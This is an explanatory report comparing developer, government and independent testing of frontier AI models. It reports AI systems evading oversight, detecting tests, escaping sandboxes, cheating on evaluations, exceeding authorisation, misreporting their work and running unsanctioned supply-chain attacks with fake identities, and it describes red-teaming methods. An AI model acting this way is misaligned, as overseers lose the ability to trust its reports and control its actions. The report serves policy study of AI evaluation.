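# Who should run the safety experiments on frontier AI models: developers, regulators or independent evaluators

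## What safety experiments on frontier models are, and who can run them

An AI safety experiment tests a model or its safeguards to help people judge how dangerous the model is. Companies and governments argue over experiments on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers, the companies that train these models and control access to them, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also do much of the testing, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

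Outsiders want a larger part in that work, and developers have begun to offer one. In September 2026 executives of six US technology companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The promise is voluntary, and it leaves open how much of the work an outsider would do, because running an experiment involves several separate jobs and an outsider can do one without doing the others.

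### Four kinds of experiment

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators measure whether a model could do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it. Testing this directly, for example on a real power grid, would be too dangerous, so evaluators use proxy tasks. In the usual procedure, as *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes it, evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design a proxy task for each, try to get the model to do the task, and take some action if it succeeds, such as holding back the release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes testing hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model gets a set of software tools and must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Evaluators often want a helpful-only model for dangerous-capability tests,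 meaning a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal conceals what the model can do.

Safeguard tests check whether those refusals hold. Testers try to get around them with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, a practice known as red-teaming. According to Business Standard, a model may refuse a dangerous request but supply the same information after the user gradually changes the context. Tests that use only single prompts would miss this failure.

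In an alignment test, evaluators check whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has the chance to do otherwise. In OpenAI's test on tasks that required operating a computer, the share of outcomes in which the model misbehaved fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But when OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, it found that the model had begun to recognise when someone was watching and altered its explanations to suit. Recognising a test, known as evaluation awareness, can change how a model behaves. A lower rate of misbehaviour alone therefore does not show whether a model behaves better or has become better at detecting tests. Researchers differ on how far the problem has gone. Dan Selsam of OpenAI has written that developers are losing the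 ability to evaluate models that believe no one is watching, while Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence against current models gaming their tasks for any very long-term goal.

Reviews of incidents and of internal use start from records of what a model has already done. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they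 rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Internal use can also be reviewed when there has been no incident. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied participating companies' most capable internal models and confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model.

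Most developers publish the results of a model's safety tests in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, classes three models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and as below "High" in AI self-improvement. A safety case is a more ambitious document that gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barnett and Thiergart point out that when the evidence is a model's failure at proxy tasks, the argument holds only if the evaluators thought of every relevant threat and tried hard enough to draw out the model's capabilities, and if a model that fails the proxy would also fail at the real task. They doubt that anyone can currently justify all three assumptions for models acting on their own. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for outside tests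 to certify a system as safe.

### During training, before release and after

A model can do harm before its release if someone steals it or it escapes containment, which is the reason to test it during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives two examples from agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

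Outside teams have little time to test a model before its release. OpenAI has given them early checkpoints (saved versions of an unfinished model) since GPT-4, but they must fit their work to the launch. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with Astra and shortened its assessment to fit. Both periods are too short for the AI Security Institute's most thorough tests, which can include experiments on whether people do better at a task with the model's help. The Institute allows several weeks for those tests and a few days for automated ones.

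Anyone can test a model after release, at least through the public product. Testing at this stage is also necessary because a released system keeps changing. Its developer may connect it to web search, or an outsider may publish software that improves the same model's performance. The AI Security Institute lists both as reasons to test again.

### Seven tasks

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits an audit into three steps: developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Dividing it into seven tasks suits frontier models better, because much of the current dispute is about who supplies the model, who may publish and who acts on the result. One example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed on 26 June 2026, the same day METR published an outside evaluation of it. METR (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) show who did which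 tasks.

| Task | Who held it for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Choose the question and the danger threshold | METR chose what to measure in its own test; OpenAI set the risk thresholds in its own framework |
| Design the test | METR, with its own suite of software tasks |
| Supply the model and computing power | OpenAI, including a version without safeguards |
| Run the test | METR |
| Analyse the raw results | METR |
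| Publish | METR, after OpenAI's communications and legal team had reviewed and approved the text |
| Decide what follows | OpenAI, which limited the preview to a small group of partners at the US government's request |

METR's work was an independent evaluation by the usual standards of the field, and OpenAI still held or shared four of the seven tasks.

Whoever does each task has some influence over the outcome. Whoever picks the question can leave out an awkward one, and whoever sets the threshold decides how bad a result must be before it counts. The AI Security Institute thinks governments should have a significant role in setting thresholds. Whoever designs the test affects which risk it measures. To test whether a model could help an inexperienced attacker, the Institute advises using prompts that such a person would write; expert prompts would measure a different risk. Analysing the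 results can also involve judgement, and METR warned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how its own staff handled them.

Kevin Frazier, who directs AI innovation and law at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks access to computing power could determine who does safety research. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, he warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with specialised chips and tokens (the units in which developers meter a model's use) can hold the laboratories to account.

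A government can also make the release decision itself, whoever ran the tests. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The paper also lists proposals for more durable arrangements, each of which would reassign different tasks. A law requiring testing before release could let the state set the threshold and make the decision while company staff still ran the tests. Support for independent evaluators would have them design, run and analyse the tests, but could leave the decision with the developer. A third proposal would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US securities brokers regulate themselves, and have an industry-wide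 body set standards. People who say they favour "independent testing" may mean any of these.

### Who could hold the tasks, and what they would see

The developer has the model, the staff who built it and a commercial stake in the result. There are two kinds of government body. A regulator has legal power to demand information from a developer, or to restrict or fine it. A government testing institute tests models but does not necessarily have these powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is one such institute. Five large developers let it test their models before release, and The Next Web describes this arrangement as voluntary and without a basis in statute.

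An auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors work from "deep, secure access to non-public information", as financial auditors do, and treats them as a complement to regulation. Independent researchers, at universities or nonprofits, usually have no contract with the developer, and those without a relationship to the laboratories often cannot get full access, according to Tech Policy Press. METR falls between these types. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies supply it with access and tokens.

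Testers can have different degrees of access to a model. The most limited is the public interface, where the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do and usage limits may leave a tester with too few runs for a reliable result. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides fuller access into three kinds. With black-box access, a tester sees only inputs and outputs, though the developer may also provide a helpful-only model or the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. That text can help a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester inspect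 the model's internal activations and weights and retrain it. The paper treats information about the model and time to work as separate dimensions, since a tester with full access to the weights but only three days to use it may still learn little.

Employee-level access includes the model and the internal tools, documents and staff available to the developer's own risk team. METR has asked for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones). Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer's offices or systems for a period, may or may not have this access. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have it. Two months later, OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Goodfire and two other assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat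 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### The argument from access and authority

Critics of the present arrangement tend to reason as follows.

1. The public bodies with legal authority over developers lack access to the systems.
2. The developers hold the relevant evidence.
3. Nobody can reproduce that evidence from outside.
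4. Oversight therefore depends on what developers choose to test and show, unless someone moves access, authority or both.

Premise 1 is factual, and whether it holds varies by country, depending on the statutes and contracts. Premise 2 is also factual and is little disputed. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote that the companies have "substantial non-public information" about their systems' capabilities and risks, and only weak obligations to share it with governments. OpenAI responded by defending its safety record and the need for confidentiality, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024).

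Premise 3 is contested. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, since anyone can download the models. For closed models, Goyal and colleagues report experiments in which more data and computing power could partly make up for less access, depending on what the auditor was looking for. Brundage and colleagues object that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a developer's test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. The premise may also be true of only some experiments. An outsider can repeat a hacking test on a released model, but nobody can repeat the Hugging Face break-in, and an investigator would need OpenAI's logs to find out what the agents did.

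The step to the conclusion can also be challenged, because it assumes that nothing else forces developers to disclose. Some US state laws already require them to report safety incidents, although *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that these laws do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence a developer must keep. People who accept the conclusion still disagree about how bad it is. An article in Just Security on Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model called it alarming that a government had to rely on a company's goodwill rather than law. OpenAI's spokesperson argued in 2024 that a developer has its own reasons to test well, since large companies would not be using its models if they were unsafe or did not work.

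## The case for developers running the experiments

Developers argue that they have their own reasons to test well, know their models better than anyone else, and can act faster on a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, makes this case in a report on third-party assessments. It says outsiders can add independence and specialist knowledge, but that their assessments "complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes".

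### What a developer can test that others can't

A dangerous-capability test works only if the tester draws out everything the model can do, which takes skill with prompts, tools and the "harness", the software that lets a model work through a long task. Developers build much of this themselves. METR, a specialist evaluator with its own test suite, disclosed that it still drew on OpenAI's knowledge when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, using a setup guide OpenAI supplied for the harness of its coding product, Codex. The Forum adds that few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments, and that there are still few people who have both skill at drawing out capabilities and deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity.

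Some tests also need data that only the developer holds. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes OpenAI's "deployment simulation", in which researchers take a sample of real conversations between users and an older model and have the new model respond instead. OpenAI did something similar with coding tasks from its own employees. In about 0.25% of those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

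METR's test of the same model went less well. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measuring length by how long the task would take a person. Its estimate was about 11.3 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. This comparison favours the developer, though the two tests measured different things. An outsider could also run a deployment simulation if OpenAI shared the conversations.

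Developers can also test a model before anyone, including their own staff, uses it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before internal use. An outside team that receives the model two weeks before launch gets it too late to run this kind of test.

### Speed and secrecy

In August 2026, after internal evaluations of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had to respond much more quickly on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the company's network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after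 15 minutes and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

A government office or a visiting auditor would struggle to match that speed. But most of the advantage comes from OpenAI's power to stop its own training run. OpenAI would keep that power no matter who did the monitoring, and an embedded evaluator could raise the same alert. Speed is therefore a better reason to leave the emergency stop with the developer than to leave every experiment there.

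Secrecy is another reason for developers to run the experiments. A detailed description of a safeguard can help someone defeat it, and a helpful-only model is dangerous if it leaks. The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary" and developers to protect their training data and model weights. But it accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise to test in classified fields. Governments hold the sensitive knowledge in those fields, so secrecy there is a reason to involve an outsider.

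### The burden of proof

Some people who distrust developers still want them to do the testing, because they think whoever builds a dangerous product should have to show that it is safe. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on model evaluations, objects to treating a model as safe once an independent team has failed to find anything wrong with it. The essay argues that the worst outcome, permanent loss of human control, is far worse than getting the benefits some years late. Evaluators may never have tests good enough to catch every danger, particularly if a model hides what it can do. Independent teams will also probably have less money, expertise and access than the developer, so it makes little sense to give them the harder job.

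The essay's model is drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a company do extensive research on a new drug, report the risks and wait for approval, rather than sending out a team to prove that the drug is harmful. (There is separate evidence on whether company-run drug trials favour the company's product.) *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the milder proposal that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a long history in safety-critical industries.

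The drug analogy supports a smaller role for developers than they might want. Under the essay's proposal, they would design and run the tests, but a government body, or one the government approves, would review the evidence. Developers would no longer have the final say on what the results mean.

Karnofsky (2024) identified another difficulty with the analogy in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. A drug trial measures effects on health indicators defined in advance, and nuclear regulators calculate the chance of a specific kind of accident. AI developers have no comparable list of defined harms. The possible harms are broad and vague, there are few past cases to learn from, and good evidence might arrive only once dangerous systems exist. Karnofsky thought mature methods could take decades to develop.

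His answer was to manage risk the way technology companies build products, by releasing something early and improving it. He had in mind "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. The first versions would be vague and poorly justified. He thought critics should worry less about this lack of rigour and pay more attention to how often companies revised their commitments and whether they eventually resolved the open questions.

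These two arguments for developers conflict. *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that companies should have to provide proof of safety, and favours caution until they can. Karnofsky starts from the fact that nobody can provide it yet, and considers a long delay unappealing and unrealistic. A developer would be using only the convenient part of each argument if it cited drug approval to justify running the tests, then cited the immaturity of the science to justify judging its own results.

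### From a test result to a decision

Large developers have written if-then commitments into company policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the usual procedure, as the Forum describes it, the company first names a severe harm, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for it. Its staff test whether the model crosses the threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, test those, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company then decides whether to continue training or release the model, and usually reports the tests in a system card.

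OpenAI applied the whole procedure to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. A model meets OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can discover unknown security flaws and work out how to attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, strengthened its protections against misuse, and released the model. According to Fortune (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI had planned to release at that level. A company can therefore still release a model that crosses even the highest threshold, but it must take precautions, and the company itself decides whether they are good enough.

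The procedure can also affect training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs until 28 August, when it judged that new security requirements had been met. Governments have also begun to take an interest in these policies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around oversight.

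### The model OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent example of a developer holding back a release because of its own tests. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but shelved the release at the end of September because the model had done worse than its predecessor in two internal safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, tried to use external tools when that was unsafe, and did not always report accurately what it had done.

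GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in that it was less prone to give up when a task became hard, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But a model that persists at hard tasks may also keep going when it should stop. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off and said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

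This is evidence for the developers' side. OpenAI's staff found the problem, and the company gave up a major product launch the day before its annual developer conference. But the evidence is limited. The decision came after a summer of escaped agents and public criticism, so it doesn't show what a developer would do without that scrutiny. Press accounts also do not identify the two evaluations or say how badly the model did.

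The second problem is clearer when GPT-6.1 Astra is compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Sol, too, misbehaved more often than its predecessor, but went ahead with a limited preview because it reasoned that the absolute rate remained low. Perhaps Astra was much worse, or perhaps OpenAI had raised its standard after the Hugging Face break-in. Either would be a reasonable explanation, but outsiders can't tell which is right without seeing the results and the standard OpenAI applied.

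### What outsiders checked for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives three main conclusions under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. On AI research and development, it finds that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of their work. It considers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. In its summary of these conclusions, Anthropic cites external testing only for the one about AI research and development.

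METR did testing of that kind, unpaid, over 10 business days. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research or would now do so. But METR (2026) warned that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold", and that it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic described the external findings as "consistent with this determination", which can be accurate but could still make readers think METR checked more than it did. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

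Anthropic reported unfavourable results about its own model. In tests without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. It also got worse at handling long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. A company that wanted only good publicity would have left these results out. But they are easier to find in the system card than in the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), where the safety passage opens with the model's record score on Anthropic's own alignment test.

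In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, suspected that there was more, and worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. The assessment was therefore less sensitive than it should have been, which could matter a great deal for a more dangerous model.

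The finding on AI research is now disputed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz discussed the system card for a later Anthropic model and titled his section on one of its autonomy risks "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

### Commercial interest

The most common objection to developers running the experiments is that they profit from good results. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, "The AI companies kind of both do the homework and grade the homework". The financial pressure may be growing, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings when they publicly disagreed in August 2026 about whether to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

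Developers reply that unsafe products are bad for business, and they can now point to GPT-6.1 Astra. The faults in that case were ones customers would notice, such as an agent ignoring limits and misreporting its work. The commercial incentive is much weaker for rare disasters whose victims are not customers, such as an attack with a biological weapon, because those victims have no business to withdraw.

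The Forum also replies that outsiders can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. It says that repeating a test "often reveals subtle but important issues", including errors in how the developer ran it, and that reviewers look out for companies that use supportive data selectively or treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The possibility of outside checks is a good reason to have developers test first, but the problems those checks find are an equally good reason not to rely on developers' tests alone.

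### Late and missing reports

In spring 2025, two developers released models without the safety information people expected. Companies had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and until then outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card.

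Google replied that the first release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. Others noted that the White House promise did not require a report on the day of release. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), OpenAI's spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get its own system card, although OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

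Each reply is plausible, but both lapses show that the developer decided for itself whether its promise applied, by choosing what to call the model. Neither shows that the company skipped its tests or that the model was dangerous.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early company policies and found that all provided for halting development and deployment if safeguards were too weak to manage the risks. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

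The argument for such a condition is that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful rival builds the same thing a few months later. The new policy also relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps, which outsiders can examine. Karnofsky's approach assumes that companies will revise their commitments as they learn.

But revision can weaken a commitment as easily as improve it, and this one concerned what happens after a bad test result. A developer may run excellent experiments, find that its safeguards are inadequate, and continue anyway because a competitor is close behind. The experiments would then have informed the decision without constraining it. Only a rule that the company cannot change by itself, or an agreement that also binds its competitors, would prevent this.

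### Developers testing each other's models

A rival developer has skills that many outside evaluators lack, and no reason to make the model look safer than it is. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published the results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

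Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. They were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. On questions designed to tempt a model into making up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

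Rivalry seems to have done some good here. Each company published unwelcome findings about the other, and Anthropic published one that favoured its competitor. Because they used different test suites, each company also learned things about its own models that its staff might not have thought to look for.

The same rivalry limits the method. The exchange covered models that were already public, so it could not affect their release. A company has reason not to show a competitor an unreleased model, its internal monitoring or the details of its training, which an outsider most needs to see to judge internal risks. Two companies that test each other regularly might also become lenient, since a harsh report can provoke one in return.

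## The case for government running the experiments

A government body sells no models, so it loses no revenue when a model fails a test, and it has no competing product to promote. Supporters of public testing add that governments answer to voters, who would suffer from a disaster whether or not they were customers. A government body can also use classified information about weapons and attackers, and give every developer's model the same test. A legislature can then attach legal penalties to the results.

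The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that conflicts of interest can affect the choice of which risks to test as well as the results. It also notes that working out how a model could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them.

### Why self-regulation might not be enough

The best-known early version of the argument is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which gives three reasons why frontier models need special rules. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and the abilities can spread quickly to people who ignore the original safeguards. One company's mistake can therefore harm many people who had no say in it.

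"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) describes self-regulation as an important first step, but probably not enough. It argues that governments would need to set safety standards, require developers to register and report their work, and enforce the rules. The paper considers two ways to enforce them: a supervisory authority that can punish violations, or a licence that a company must hold before it releases a model and perhaps before it develops one. Contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the paper notes that not everyone listed endorsed every claim.

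This argument supports government power over developers but doesn't show that government should run the experiments, since a state could leave the testing to companies and fine those that refuse. The case for officials running tests themselves also depends on a regulator being unable to judge a developer's evidence without producing some of its own, or on only a government having the knowledge to design certain tests.

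### Regulator or adviser

Supporters of government testing have two arrangements in mind. A regulator could run the tests and act on the results, or a testing institute such as AISI could pass its findings to ministers, security agencies, developers and the public, who would decide what to do. AISI published two years of results in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described them as information for decision makers, with no policy recommendations.

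A regulator can compel a reluctant company to cooperate, but a company that fears a fine has a reason to hand over only what the law requires. An advisory body may find it easier to get early access to models and have frank conversations with developers, but it depends on others to act on its findings.

The most detailed American proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced that September. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model without complying, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would run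 classified tests, with attackers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors", and would arrange independent and blind assessments where feasible. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill is weaker than this list suggests. The ban on release applies to companies that refuse to take part or withhold information, but the bill does not make a good result a condition of release. A developer could cooperate fully, receive a terrible report and release the model the next day. The ban also covers only release outside the company, although the duty to take part begins when a developer starts to train a covered model. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licensing. It would also have to develop options as drastic as nationalisation in case superintelligence seemed likely. The bill would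 therefore create a compulsory version of the advisory institute, and a regulator might follow later.

Supporters of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill value it mainly for the information it would give the government. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with human extinction from AI, welcomed the "situational awareness" that the government would gain. The White House was warning at the time that regulation could hold back innovation and help China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 Legisletter's page on the Act still listed that as the latest action.

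### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics who suspected Anthropic was exaggerating. Anthropic's own tests could not settle the dispute, because a developer can gain from making a model look powerful as well as from making it look safe.

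The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, which made it the first model to do so. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates the computers that control industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in that network's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones.

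Nobody was defending these networks, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a month later that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% on AISI's expert-level tasks, which test narrower hacking skills.

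AISI's tests confirmed both Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance and the sceptics' claim that it had close competition. AISI could confirm both because it had given two companies' models the same tests under the same conditions. The improvement between checkpoints also showed that results from testing an early version can be out of date within weeks.

AISI's position also lets it notice industry-wide problems. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat, and that models often did so without mentioning it in their reasoning. Cheating is a problem for AISI too, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have an ability it lacks.

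### Testing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within what a user had authorised. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol.

AISI tested the same quality before the model's release and got a very different result. It gave the model hard hacking challenges in a simulated environment and checked whether the model would attack people unconnected to the challenges. It looked particularly for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people use. AISI turned off the filters that normally block hacking to see what the model itself would do.

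According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but Astra's rate was 29.2%. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's own account, adds that Astra frequently reasoned about the limits of its task and then often broke them. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to certain local systems, the model still occasionally attacked others.

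Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and this counts slightly in its favour. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of the attacks, but Astra sometimes went ahead even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's result and AISI's can both be correct. Most programming requests give a model little reason to attack anyone, while a very hard hacking challenge gives it a strong one. AISI had also removed the filters that customers' requests pass through. The 29.2% therefore doesn't estimate how Astra behaves in ordinary use. AISI warned that the model may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation, but AISI thought similar behaviour was possible outside one.

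AISI added evidence of a serious failure that a better average could hide, in an area where OpenAI was claiming progress. However, AISI had based the test on earlier incidents, and acknowledged that finding kinds of failure no model has yet shown remains an unsolved problem. It published its findings on 28 September 2026, after OpenAI had released the model.

### From a test result to public advice

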